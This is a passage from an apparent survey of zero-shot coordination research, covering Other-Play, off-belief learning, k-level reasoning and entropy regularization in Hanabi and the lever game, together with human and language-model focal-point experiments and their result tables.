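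The results would depend heavily on how fast the simulated partners learn. In the example, the partner changes sides after a single surprise. If it assumed that people follow their own rule only six times in ten, it would need to see the agent go left four times before it considered the agent more likely to keep left than right. An agent trained only with fast learners could learn to ignore its partner's convention and wait for the partner to switch, which would leave it in a slower person's way for several rounds. A designer who doesn't know how fast people learn should vary the speed from partner to partner. Before training an agent with the simulator, the designer should also check it against recordings of people who change partners.

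## Training that ignores arbitrary labels

Training with varied partners prepares an agent for habits that differ from its own. Designers can also try to stop the agent from forming arbitrary habits, so that it makes only the choices a stranger could work out from the task.

### The lever game

Hu and colleagues introduce their training method, Other-Play, with a game for two strangers. Each player pulls one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. If both pull the same lever, they score 1 point for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. They score nothing if they pull different levers.

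In self-play, the players settle on one of the nine levers that pay a full point. But nothing distinguishes these levers from one another, so agents from separate training runs pull the same one only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Strangers do much better with the tenth lever, which pays slightly less but is the only one that both can single out.

Training with a partner population doesn't produce this solution. Treutlein and colleagues point out that if the partners all come from self-play, none of them pulls the tenth lever, and the best response is to choose among the other nine. The tenth lever is a good choice only if the partner has also prepared to coordinate with strangers, as zero-shot coordination assumes.

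### Relabelling a game

The nine levers are interchangeable because of a symmetry, a relabelling of states, observations and actions that leaves the task unchanged. Formally, φ maps each of these sets one-to-one onto itself, and it is a symmetry if the following holds for all states s and s′, actions a and observations o:

P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a)

R(φ(s), φ(a), φ(s′)) = R(s, a, s′)

O(φ(o) | φ(s), φ(a)) = O(o | s, a)

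P is the probability of the next state, R is the reward and O is the probability of an observation. For example, if a robot has to reach the middle of a square room, mirroring the room from left to right is a symmetry as long as the actions "left" and "right" are also swapped. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. In Hanabi, any reshuffling of the five colours is a symmetry, which makes 120 in total.

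A relabelling also turns one policy into another:

φ(π)(φ(a) | φ(h)) = π(a | h)

If π hints red to mean "play your newest card", φ(π) might hint blue to mean the same thing. The two policies score equally well in self-play but fail when paired with each other.

### The Other-Play objective

Other-Play looks for the policy that does best when the partner follows a randomly relabelled version of it:

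maximise the average over φ of J(π¹, φ(π²))

Here π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the policy, and every symmetry is equally likely. In the lever game, pulling lever 3 scores 1/9 on average, because the relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine interchangeable levers, while pulling the tenth lever scores 0.9.

The formula relabels only one player, but Hu and colleagues prove that the score is the same when both players get independent random relabellings:

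1. Relabelling both players in the same way changes nothing, so J(π¹, φ₂(π²)) = J(φ₁(π¹), φ₁φ₂(π²)).
2. If φ₂ is equally likely to be any symmetry, then so is φ₁φ₂, whatever φ₁ is. Shuffling a thoroughly shuffled pack of cards leaves it just as random.
3. The average is therefore the same as the average of J(φ₁(π¹), φ₂(π²)) over independent φ₁ and φ₂.

Two designers with no common labels are in this position, because each writes the policy using their own labels. Hu and colleagues conclude that Other-Play is the best learning rule the designers could agree on, and that neither would gain by using a different one.

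The training loop needs only a small change to self-play:

1. At the start of each episode, draw a separate random symmetry for each player.
2. Translate everything the player observes into its own labels, and translate its chosen actions back.
3. Update the policy from the shared reward, as in ordinary self-play.

In Hanabi, a red card might appear blue to one player and green to the other. A private code that depends on a particular colour then fails during training, so the agents don't learn it.

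### Other-Play in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues started from the Simplified Action Decoder, then a leading self-play method for Hanabi. They also tried adding an auxiliary task, where the network predicts whether a card is playable, discardable or unknown. They trained 12 agents with each method, using four network designs and three random seeds for each design.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
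|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| Base agent with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| With auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| With auxiliary task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

These differences don't show up in the self-play scores. Other-Play raised the base agent's cross-play score by nearly 13 points, but the auxiliary task raised it by 15 without using any symmetries. Hu and colleagues think the task encourages agents to rely on what hints literally reveal. Adding Other-Play to the auxiliary task raises the score by another 4.4 points, but by only 1.4 when one odd agent is excluded, as in the last column. An Other-Play agent also outscored a self-play agent in a small trial with 20 human players.

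Some secret conventions survived Other-Play because reshuffling the colours doesn't affect the difference between a colour hint and a number hint. Agents can still attach a hidden meaning to colour hints in general. One agent used every colour hint, whatever the colour, as a command to play the fifth card. The agent with the best cross-play mostly used colour hints to mean "keep this card" or to prepare for a number hint, so the two played badly together.

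### Several best policies

Treutlein and colleagues formalized the designers' situation as the label-free coordination problem, in which each designer receives the same game with randomly shuffled labels. The goal is to find the shared training algorithm that gives the designers' agents the highest expected score when they play together.

Other-Play solves this problem only if all its best policies are compatible. In Treutlein and colleagues' counterexample, two players choose between two levers in each of two rounds. A match earns 1 and a mismatch loses 1, and after the first round each player sees what the other did. At first, they can only choose at random. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't match, they have to choose at random again, because the players are interchangeable and nothing determines which should switch.

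The table gives the expected totals, calculated from these rules.

| | Partner repeats after a match | Partner switches after a match |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeat after a match** | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Switch after a match** | −0.5 | 0.5 |

This is much like the restaurant game. Both policies tie for best under Other-Play, and some training runs learned one and some the other. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that such ties may explain why the base agent with Other-Play scores over 8 points lower in cross-play than in self-play in Hanabi.

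They fixed the problem with a tie-breaking function that ranks the best policies the same way for every designer. In their experiments, a neural network with fixed random weights assigned each policy a number based on its games, and each designer kept the policy with the highest number from up to 32 candidates. They proved that Other-Play with a suitable tie-breaker is optimal for the label-free problem.

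Sharing a random network is as arbitrary as agreeing to swerve right, and zero-shot coordination was meant to exclude such agreements. Treutlein and colleagues therefore conclude that the label-free problem does not capture this aim. They propose letting designers share general ideas but not code, parameters or random seeds, though they admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague. A preference for simple policies might count as a general idea, and it would favour repeating an earlier choice, as precedent does in Lewis's account.

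Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether coding details disrupt Other-Play. Cross-play studies normally change only the random seed, but they made 22 versions of the program, which differed in details such as network type and starting weights. They tested these in Yokai, a recent alternative to Hanabi. Among the 11 versions that learned to play competently, agents averaged 4.89 points with agents from the same version and 4.85 with agents from other versions. This suggests that coding details do little harm, but all the versions came from one team and one base algorithm. Independent designers might also interpret a written description of Other-Play differently.

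### Building symmetries in, and finding them

Other-Play rewards agents for respecting symmetries, while *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) builds this into the network itself. A policy π is equivariant if φ(π) = π for every symmetry φ. If the colours in a position are swapped, for example, the policy makes the same move with the colours swapped in the same way.

One general way to make any policy equivariant is to average it over the relabellings:

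π̄(a | h) = average over φ of π(φ(a) | φ(h))

This isn't enough to make the policy good. Averaging "pull lever 3" gives "pull one of the nine at random", which is equivariant but scores only 0.11. If the constraint applies during training, however, a policy can score at most 0.11 by using the nine levers, so training favours the tenth.

Both methods need the symmetries listed in advance, and computing them can be infeasible in a large game. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) learn approximate symmetries instead. They look for relabellings that turn any of the best self-play policies into another equally good one, even if the relabelling changes the rules of the game. Suppose matching on one action earns a reward of 1 immediately, and matching on another earns a reward of 1 a step later. Swapping the actions changes the rules, but the two conventions are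 equally good, so strangers could still choose differently.

Other-Play needs a set of relabellings of the right size. It is the same as self-play if the set is empty, but if the set includes every possible rearrangement of policies, the agent also has to prepare for the bad ones and learns a best response to a random player. Muglich and colleagues report better cross-play with their learned relabellings than with the game's exact symmetries.

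### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) targets the inferences that agents draw from each other's actions, and its method needs no list of symmetries. Suppose a partner reveals that a card is green. If the two players by convention reveal only playable cards, the hint also means "play this". Off-belief learning begins with an agent that takes the hint to mean only "green".

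The method starts from a policy π₀ that acts at random. The new policy, π₁, chooses each action as if π₀ had taken all the actions so far and π₁ will take all the later ones:

Q(a | h) = expected reward from action a and everything after it, if π₀ produced h and π₁ plays from here on

π₁(a | h) ∝ exp(Q(a | h) ÷ T)

T is a small number that allows some randomness. By Bayes' rule, the agent can't infer what a random partner knows from its actions, because the partner would have been equally likely to take them whatever it knew. The agent therefore learns only what the rules of the game guarantee, such as the colour of a card. It still expects its partner to act sensibly from now on, so it has a reason to give useful hints.

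The next level repeats the procedure with π₁ in place of π₀. Suppose a third of the possible green cards are playable. After a "green" hint, a level-1 agent gives the card a 33% chance of being playable. If level-1 players hint playable cards three times as often as others, a level-2 agent raises this to 60%. The model of Hawkins and colleagues similarly starts from a literal listener, but people in that model then learn what a particular partner means by a word, while an off-belief agent gets its meanings from the level below.

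With π₀ and T fixed, training has only one possible result. In the last turn, π₀ determines the player's beliefs, which determine its choice. The same is then true of the turn before, and so on back to the first. In self-play, beliefs and policy depend on each other, so several combinations can be stable.

To do this in Hanabi, Hu and colleagues train one network to predict a player's own hand as if the previous level had chosen all the moves so far. The agent then learns from imaginary hands drawn from these predictions. The table gives average scores with three unfamiliar partners: a bot that mainly hints numbers, one that mainly hints colours, and one trained to imitate human play.

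| Agent | Same method, other runs | Number bot | Colour bot | Human clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

The level-1 score shows that a pair can earn nearly 21 points without any conventions. The Other-Play agents did well with the number bot because it was also an Other-Play agent, and they had all come to rely on number hints. They failed with a partner that preferred colours. Agents at higher off-belief levels scored better with the colour bot, but their scores with the number bot fell slightly after level 2, so the conventions they derived suit some partners better than others.

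The uniqueness proof covers games in which players take turns. If players move at the same time, the designer has to put their moves in an artificial order and hide each move until all of them are complete. Even then, players in the lever game don't choose the tenth lever, which is the sensible answer. The player who comes second in the order assumes that the other chose at random, so it expects 0.10 from a lever that pays 1 and only 0.09 from the tenth. It therefore picks one of the other nine, which leads the first player to do the same.

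### Making k-level reasoning work

K-level reasoning, an idea from behavioural game theory, also starts with a random player. Level 1 is the best response to the random player, level 2 is the best response to level 1, and so on. Unlike an off-belief agent, a level-1 player expects its partner to keep acting at random, so it has no reason to give up anything to send a hint that the partner won't use.

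In the Other-Play paper, Hu and colleagues trained ten levels one after another in Hanabi and scored at most 6.87 points in cross-play. A related method, in which each level responds to a mixture of all lower levels, reached only 2.48. They called these results unsurprising in hindsight because these methods are bound to fail in the lever game.

Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, nevertheless made the idea work, mainly by training all the levels at the same time. Each level keeps learning to respond to the level below, using a regularly updated copy of it. With five levels, the cross-play score was 17.17 when the levels were trained one after another and 22.14 when they were trained together. It reached 23.29 with an additional agent that learned a best response to all the levels, with more weight on the top two. Even the levels trained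 one after another scored far higher than in 2020, so much of the earlier failure probably came from how the method was implemented.

Cui and colleagues then paired level-5 agents with their own level-4 partners and with level-4 agents from other runs.

| Training | Score with own partner | Score with others | Games lost on lives, own partner | Games lost on lives, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level after another | 22.77 | 17.04 | 0.4% | 19.8% |
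| All levels together | 23.47 | 23.16 | 0.4% | 0.6% |

A level that learns with a fully trained partner can adapt to that partner's quirks. When the levels learn together, the partner starts out nearly random and changes throughout, much like the half-trained copies in Fictitious Co-Play. The agent therefore sees a wider range of positions, and it can't infer as much from moves whose meaning keeps changing. When agents lost their last life, over 90% of the time they had expected a gain from the fatal move and losses from the safe alternatives. This suggests the positions were unfamiliar to them, as Gessler and colleagues found in Overcooked.

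### Where Hanabi cross-play stands

By 2025, plain self-play had overtaken these specialised methods. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) describes R3D2, an agent trained in self-play that did about as well with copies from other training runs as with itself. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, report the highest scores so far. They used a standard algorithm and raised only the entropy coefficient α, which sets how strongly training rewards an agent for acting at random. After training, the agent always takes its most probable action.

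| Players | Cross-play, α = 0.01 | Cross-play, higher α | Higher α, second network design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.45 | 24.45 | 24.46 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 24.28 | 24.55 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 24.10 | 24.30 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 21.27 | 23.59 |

The higher α was 0.05, except with five players, where it was 0.08. The previous best score for two players was 24.30, from a 2022 extension of off-belief learning. Since some shuffles of the deck make a perfect 25 impossible, two-player scores have almost no room to improve.

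Forkel and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the training, a high enough α leads to the same equivariant policy wherever training starts. A partner that acts almost at random can't keep to a private code, so agents do best with moves that don't need one.

The same randomness can also rule out good solutions. In a game used by Forkel and colleagues, Alice can give up points to show Bob whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob earns 10 points for a correct guess. With a high α, Alice shows him the pet if that requires giving up 3 points. If it requires giving up 8, a correct guess would still leave 2 points, but she takes a safe 1 point instead because Bob might guess wrongly even after seeing the pet. In Yokai, agents from different runs became compatible only when α was so high that they could no longer learn to play well.

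High randomness also fails in the lever game. When both players act almost at random, choosing a lever that pays 1 earns about 0.10 on average and choosing the tenth earns about 0.09, so the agent never learns to prefer the tenth.

| Method | Lever game (calculated) | Two-player Hanabi cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Base self-play agent | 0.11 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play with auxiliary task | 0.90 | 22.07 |
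| K-level reasoning with best response | 0.11 | 23.29 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 0.11 | 23.76 |
| Self-play with high α | 0.11 | 24.46 |

One method solves the lever game, but a different one does best in Hanabi. Hints in Hanabi have a literal meaning, which agents can build on even if they start from random play. In the lever game, players must reason about which option both can single out, because pulling a lever has no literal meaning.

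High cross-play scores also don't guarantee success with people. Other-Play agents scored 21.77 with one another but 8.55 with the clone of human play, while off-belief agents scored 23.76 with one another and 16.76 with the clone. Both methods are designed to ignore labels, including those that mean something to people.

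## Focal points and the conventions people bring

Suppose two people who cannot communicate each call heads or tails and win a prize if they match. Players who ignore the labels will match only half the time, as in the restaurant game, but most people call heads. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed this game in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He also asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they had not arranged a place or time, and most chose Grand Central Station at noon.

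Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that players must choose at random in such a game if their behaviour cannot depend on the options' labels or on which player they are. With n options, two such players match with probability 1/n. Labels help people to match but not to differ. If the players have to call opposite sides of the coin, any reason that leads one to call heads will probably lead the other to call heads too.

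### How well people do

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, designed an experiment to separate coordination from coincidence. Some people simply picked an answer to a question, while others tried to give the same answer as an unknown partner. The researchers scored each group by the probability that two of its members, drawn at random, had given the same answer. If N people take part and mᵣ of them give answer r, this is

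Σ (mᵣ ÷ N) · (mᵣ − 1) ÷ (N − 1)

For example, if six people in ten say "rose" and the other four each name a different flower, the agreement rate is 6/10 × 5/9, or 33%.

Ballestero and colleagues adapted the design for 301 Americans, who answered 12 requests such as "name a city in the world". People who could give any answer agreed 14% of the time. Those who earned a bonus for matching a partner agreed 31% of the time, and the number of different answers in a group of 50 fell from about 32 to 11. People can therefore coordinate on labels deliberately, as Mehta and colleagues had found. But they still fail to match more than two-thirds of the time on open questions, so Schelling's examples are unusually easy.

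### Why people choose the same option

People sometimes agree without trying because the same things come to mind. This is called primary salience, and it accounts for the 14%. Secondary salience, which means choosing what you expect others to choose, can explain the rise to 31%. For example, someone who likes tulips may say "rose" because she expects most people to pick it. Cognitive hierarchy theory extends the idea to further steps, where some people respond to what others would pick, others respond to those people, and so on.

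In team reasoning, a player asks "what should we do?" rather than "what will my partner do, and what should I do in response?", and looks for a rule that would work well if both players followed it. For example, two people trying to name the same positive number might each think of a favourite, but the rule "take the smallest" leads both to 1, even if 1 is neither person's favourite.

The two theories disagree about the lever game. A team reasoner pulls the tenth lever because it is the only one both players can single out. A player who expects her partner to pull a lever at random does better with one of the nine that have a higher payoff. *Focal Points Revisited* (2017) compares team reasoning with this second kind of explanation.

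*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) compared cognitive hierarchy theory with team reasoning in two experiments. One strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. Participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham picked an option freely, guessed what a partner would choose, or tried to coordinate. The table gives the average agreement rate multiplied by the number of options, as reported in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026), so random choice would score roughly 1.

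| | Pick freely | Guess the partner's choice | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Nottingham | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |

In Nottingham, most of the improvement already appears when people guess what a partner would choose. In Amsterdam, guessing barely helps, so people who were coordinating must also have been doing something else, such as looking for a rule that singles out one option.

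Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, studied games with three ways to coordinate, two of them interchangeable, as in a lever game with three levers. People were less likely to reason as a team when the option that stood out paid both players less than the others, as the tenth lever does. The tenth lever may therefore be a less obvious choice for people than for agents trained with Other-Play.

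Michael Bacharach, another economist, pointed out that people can only choose among options as they describe them. Suppose two of ten equally good levers are red and eight are blue, and one blue lever has a faint scratch. Everyone sees the colours, but only a share v of people notice the scratch. Someone who doesn't notice it can do no better than pull a red lever, which gives a 50% chance of a match with another person who does the same. Someone who notices the scratch can pull that lever instead, and if everyone else who notices it does the same, she will match with probability v. The scratched lever is the better choice if v is above 50%. A more distinctive feature is therefore not always better for coordination, because fewer people may notice it.

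Bacharach's account also applies to symmetries. Other-Play takes its symmetries from the designer's description of the task, so if that description leaves out the colours and the scratch, all ten levers are interchangeable for the agent but not for its human partner.

### The numbered levers

Now suppose the levers are numbered 1 to 10, and lever 10 pays 0.9. The numbers don't affect the payoffs, so the nine better levers are still interchangeable and Other-Play still chooses lever 10, but a person might well pull lever 1.

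If a share p of people pull lever 1, an agent that pulls it with a human partner earns p on average. If a share q pull the tenth lever, the agent earns 0.9q on average by pulling that one. The shares in the table are invented.

| People who pull lever 1 | People who pull the tenth lever | Agent's score with lever 1 | Agent's score with the tenth lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.18 |
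| 40% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.72 |

The task is the same in every row, so the agent can't work out which lever to pull by analyzing the payoffs and symmetries. The designer has to find out which lever people pull, which need not take much data. If 60% of people pull lever 1, a random sample of 50 will usually give an estimate within about 14 percentage points of that figure. But the people in the sample should believe they are playing with an agent, because they may choose differently than they would with a person.

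### Salience, precedent and taught rules

The numbers on the levers can help two people who have never played before and know nobody who has. Precedent requires some history, either between the two partners or in their community. In Oberlin, nothing about a dropped call made it obvious that the original caller should ring back, but residents had seen callers do so. A community can also teach a rule explicitly, and that rule can be far more complicated than anything people would find salient or pick up from a few examples.

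A designer can survey newcomers to a task to learn what they find salient, but can find precedents only in records of what a community has done. Taught rules are in the manual. The three also differ in how widely they apply. A driver who has learned by precedent to keep right should expect the opposite in Britain, and a player who has memorised a manual can rely on it only with others who have read it.

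### How much Hanabi players rely on conventions

Conventions usually come to researchers' attention when scores fall after a change of partner. Fukushima and Puphal measure them directly in two-player Hanabi. Whenever somebody plays a card, a program calculates the probability that the play will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player can see. The convention gap is

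average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

If five cards each have a 40% chance of failing and only one fails, the actual failure rate is 20%, which is 20 percentage points lower than expected. The players evidently had more information than the hints literally contained.

In 425 human games with 9,017 plays, the gap was 26.16 points (95% interval 24.05 to 28.28). It was 1.57 for level 1 of off-belief learning, which trains agents to take hints literally, and 21.68 for level 5. A partner who happens to hint mostly playable cards will also produce a gap, so a gap doesn't prove that the players share a convention. But the low figure for level 1 suggests that such hinting accounts for little of the gap.

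Level 5 most often plays a card right after a colour hint about that card, and in that situation the gap was almost the same for people (40.9 points) and level 5 (40.3). They differ most when a player responds to a hint about one card by playing another. When the hint was about colour, the gap was 61.3 points for people and 13.7 for level 5, and people made such plays about nine times as often.

Many of these plays fit a technique the players call a finesse. In a simplified example, every stack has reached 1 and I point out that one of your cards is a 3. You can't play a 3 yet, so the hint makes sense only if it also means something else. By agreement, it means that you should play your newest card, which should be the missing 2. Fukushima and Puphal found 193 cases where a player responded to a colour hint by playing a different card that no hint had applied to. If the hints had carried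 only their literal meaning, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did.

They suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to develop this technique. Each level interprets a hint as if the level below had given it. If the lower level never uses a hint about one card to mean another, the next level has no basis for interpreting it that way.

The larger human gap is not a sign of greater skill, since people averaged 18.52 points per game and Level 5 averaged 24.16. The higher-scoring human games in the AH2AC2 benchmark had a similar gap of 27.62 points, although that benchmark leaves out games where the players lost all three lives.

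Most of the gap also did not come from experience with a particular partner. The gap was 26.6 points for pairs who had played at least five of the recorded games together, and 22.1 for near-strangers, who appeared together only once and had played in at most two of the games. These players learned their conventions from the same published system, so they could use them with a partner they had hardly met.

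The agents' conventions are hard to remove one at a time. When Fukushima and Puphal stopped level 5 from playing a card immediately after a colour hint about it, the average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07, and many of the blocked plays reappeared a turn later. In another test, blocking eight kinds of convention separately lowered the score by a combined 0.77 points. Blocking all eight at once lowered it by 1.84, because the agents could no longer use one in place of another.

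### Do cloned players keep these conventions?

Researchers often test agents with clones of human players, so it matters whether cloning preserves the players' conventions. Fukushima and Puphal trained one clone on 1,700 human games and another on about the same number of level-5 games. Neither clone could play competently with a copy of itself. The human clone scored zero in every game, so Fukushima and Puphal measured both clones with level 5 as a partner. The table shows the convention gap in percentage points.

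| Situation | People | Level 5 | Clone of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing the newest card right after a colour hint about it | about 52 | 56.8 | 59.9 |
| Playing a card after a colour hint about another | 61.3 | 13.7 | −5.7 |
| Playing a card after a number hint about another | 41.1 | 10.3 | −8.1 |
| Playing the newest card when no hint has touched it | 48.8 | 23.5 | −32.0 |

The clone kept the common convention but did worse than literal chance in the situations where people differ most from agents. A general shortage of data doesn't explain this result, because the clone of level 5 largely preserved the pattern of its source. Fukushima and Puphal conclude that cloning misses conventions that appear rarely in the recordings.

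But level 5 hardly ever uses a hint about one card to mean another. Even a perfect clone of a person might mistake one of level 5's hints for a finesse and fail. Testing the clone with a partner who follows the human conventions would show whether it had lost those conventions or was applying them to the wrong partner. The human proxies in the AH2AC2 benchmark, which Fukushima and Puphal did not test, differ from this clone in that they learned from far more games and were trained further in self-play.

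### Looking at the same object

Strangers can also create a focal point during the interaction. If two people have to pick the same card from a table, one can look at a card and the other can follow her gaze. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a similar ability with a method called MATE (Mutual Attention for zero-shot TEaming).

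Each agent's network produces an attention map, which shows how much weight it gives to each part of the image. MATE adds three things to ordinary self-play:

1. Other-Play relabels the scene separately for each agent, so that they can't rely on a particular colour or position.
2. Each agent receives its partner's attention map from the previous step, translated into its own labels.
3. An additional training loss rewards the agent for attending to the objects that its partner is about to attend to.

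The loss is the average, over both agents and all steps, of

−Σ q(e) · log p(e)

Here p(e) is the share of the agent's attention on object e, and q(e) is larger the sooner the partner will attend to that object. During training, a separate program identifies the relevant objects, so the agents can't reduce the loss by attending to an arbitrary patch of floor.

In the Card Alignment Game, two agents have seven steps to settle on one of five cards before each makes a private choice. Other-Play prevents them from always choosing red but gives them nothing else to agree on, so they match only at the chance rate of 20%. Agents trained with MATE matched 82% of the time with partners from other training runs. Without the partner's attention map, they matched only at chance. Sharing the maps without the additional loss also left them at chance, so the extra communication channel was not enough on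 its own.

The advantage was smaller in Demo Cook Simple, the kitchen where one agent has to infer the recipe from its partner's behaviour. MATE scored 132 in cross-play, compared with 117 (standard error 11) for Other-Play and 125 (standard error 14) for self-play with a high entropy coefficient, so its lead is uncertain. Centring each agent's view on itself mattered more, with Other-Play's score rising to 117 from the 47 that Gessler and colleagues had reported.

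Benintendi and colleagues tested MATE only with artificial partners. A person can't send an attention map, so the agent would need to estimate one from gaze or gestures and show its own attention in a form people can follow.

### Keeping a policy close to human play

Another way to bring human conventions into an agent is to penalise it during training for departing from human play. Let τ(a | h) be the probability that a person would take action a after history h. If the agent maximises its expected reward minus λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from τ, the best policy at each step has the form

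π(a | h) ∝ τ(a | h) · exp(Q(a | h) ÷ λ)

Q(a | h) is the expected reward from taking action a and continuing from there. When several actions are equally good, the agent follows the human preference, but a large enough difference in reward can override it. Dizdarević and colleagues used a similar penalty to build their human proxies, and a designer can use it for the agent itself.

The weight λ has to be chosen carefully. Suppose that, with the numbered levers, 60% of people pull lever 1, 20% pull lever 10, and the rest are spread evenly over the other eight. If self-play starts from this distribution with λ = 0.5, a single update raises the agent's probability of pulling lever 1 from 60% to 80%. If training has already settled on lever 7, however, an update with λ = 0.1 leaves that lever's probability above 99%, because the reward for matching a copy of itself outweighs the penalty. With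 λ = 0.5, the probability falls to 16% and the agent abandons that lever. If λ is very large, the agent copies the human distribution and averages 0.40 with people, whereas always pulling lever 1 would earn 0.60.

A designer without recordings could describe the convention in words. A language model can then estimate how likely someone following the description is to take each action, and these probabilities can replace τ. An instruction such as "if in doubt, pull the lever with the lowest number" would be enough for the lever game. For Hanabi, the description has to cover many situations, and the model has to apply it correctly in each. DeepSeek-R1's mixed results with a written description of the Hanabi conventions show that a model can fail to do this.

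### Do language models have the same focal points?

Language models are trained on human writing, so their answers might already reflect what people find salient. In November 2025, Ballestero and colleagues gave their 12 questions to 16 models, asking each model every question 50 times under each set of instructions. The table shows how often two answers matched.

| | Any answer | Try to match | Try to differ |
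|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of the same model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The models adjusted their answers to the goal. They gave the number 1 5.8% of the time when any positive number would do, and 78.8% of the time when they had to match a partner. They matched one another far more often than people did, but were worse than people at giving different answers.

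These results don't show that a model would match a person. Suppose 90% of models choose the letter E and 10% choose A, while people do the reverse. Two models would agree 82% of the time, and so would two people. But a model and a person would agree only 18% of the time, which is the same gap as between self-play and cross-play.

Aharon and colleagues address the question more directly by giving more than 20 models the tasks from Amsterdam and Nottingham. When the options were Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening, people trying to coordinate overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models mostly split between two answers. When the options were 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people guessing a partner's choice mostly said 2000, but many models chose 1979, the only prime number.

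More reasoning didn't help. With a higher reasoning setting, GPT-oss-120B wrote longer justifications but often chose the first option on the list. The lists were shuffled, so choosing the first option would work only with a partner who saw the same order.

When told that they and their partner came from Nottingham and asked to choose accordingly, the models picked Saturday night almost every time. The same instruction didn't help when the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, of which people favoured Florida. A different prompt, which recommended the option least like the others, raised the models' agreement score to 2.86, almost the same as the human score of 2.88. But the models now chose Ontario, the only option outside the United States, so most of them would have failed to match a person.

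In another test, Aharon and colleagues paired models with recorded human choices. In the game, two players each have a square on a board and must separately decide which of them gets each disk. If they agree, the chosen player earns the disk's value; otherwise, both lose a fifth of it. Without special prompting, GPT-oss-120B earned its human partners an average of 32.0 points, compared with 18.8 for the smaller GPT-oss-20B. The larger model played much like a simple program that gives each disk to the nearest player. People and this model both seem to use distance as a cue, even though their cultural focal points can differ.

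Most of these results come from models that newer ones have surpassed. Aharon and colleagues also told the models in the Amsterdam and Nottingham tasks that their partner was another language model, so the standard prompts gave them no reason to imitate people. But Ballestero and colleagues found that describing the partner as a person changed the models' written reasoning without much effect on their answers.

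### When an agent should ignore labels

A label can help only if both partners see it and react to it in similar ways. Two robots may number the same levers in different orders because their makers wired them differently. A person looking at the levers from the other side may count from the opposite end. In these cases, one player's lever 1 could be any lever to the other. Relabelling the levers during training prepares the agent for this.

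Relying on a convention that the partner doesn't follow can be worse than using no convention. Fukushima and Puphal paired a level-5 off-belief learning agent with a level-1 agent. After a colour hint, the level-5 agent often plays the card at once, which is nearly always safe when its partner is a copy of itself. When the hints came from the level-1 agent, these plays failed 13.3% of the time. The mixed pair averaged 19.33 points, less than the 21.09 that two level-1 agents earned by taking hints literally.

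Labels are also a liability when agents need to make different choices. Two copies of a language model trying to avoid each other may both pick the same obscure city. An agent that picks uniformly at random among n options avoids a clash with probability (n − 1)/n, whatever the other player does.

An agent may also have to work with both people and label-free agents. Suppose a share m of its partners are label-free agents that always pull the tenth lever. The rest are people, of whom 60% pull lever 1 and 20% pull the tenth. The two choices then earn

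Lever 1: 0.6 · (1 − m)

Tenth lever: 0.9 · m + 0.18 · (1 − m)

Lever 1 is better as long as m is below about 32%. If the agent can tell before choosing whether its partner is a person, it can pull lever 1 with people and the tenth lever with other agents.

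## Inferring the partner's type or adapting without a partner model

An agent that can follow several conventions still has to find out which one its current partner expects. Designers can give it this ability in two main ways. An explicit agent keeps a probability for each partner type, updates the probabilities after every action it sees, and uses them to plan. An implicit agent has a recurrent network, whose memory changes from step to step and changes the agent's behaviour with it, but the designer doesn't specify any hypotheses about the partner.

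### Updating the odds

Suppose type A partners pass on the right with probability 0.8, and type B partners do so with probability 0.3. Each time the agent sees its partner pass on the right, it multiplies the odds of type A by 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or 2.67. If it starts with even odds, two such passes bring them to 7.1 to 1, a probability of 0.88. Each time the partner does something else, the agent multiplies the odds by 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or 0.29.

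Over a whole history of actions, Bayes' rule becomes

P(θ | h) ∝ P(θ) · π_θ(a₁) · π_θ(a₂) · … · π_θ(aₜ)

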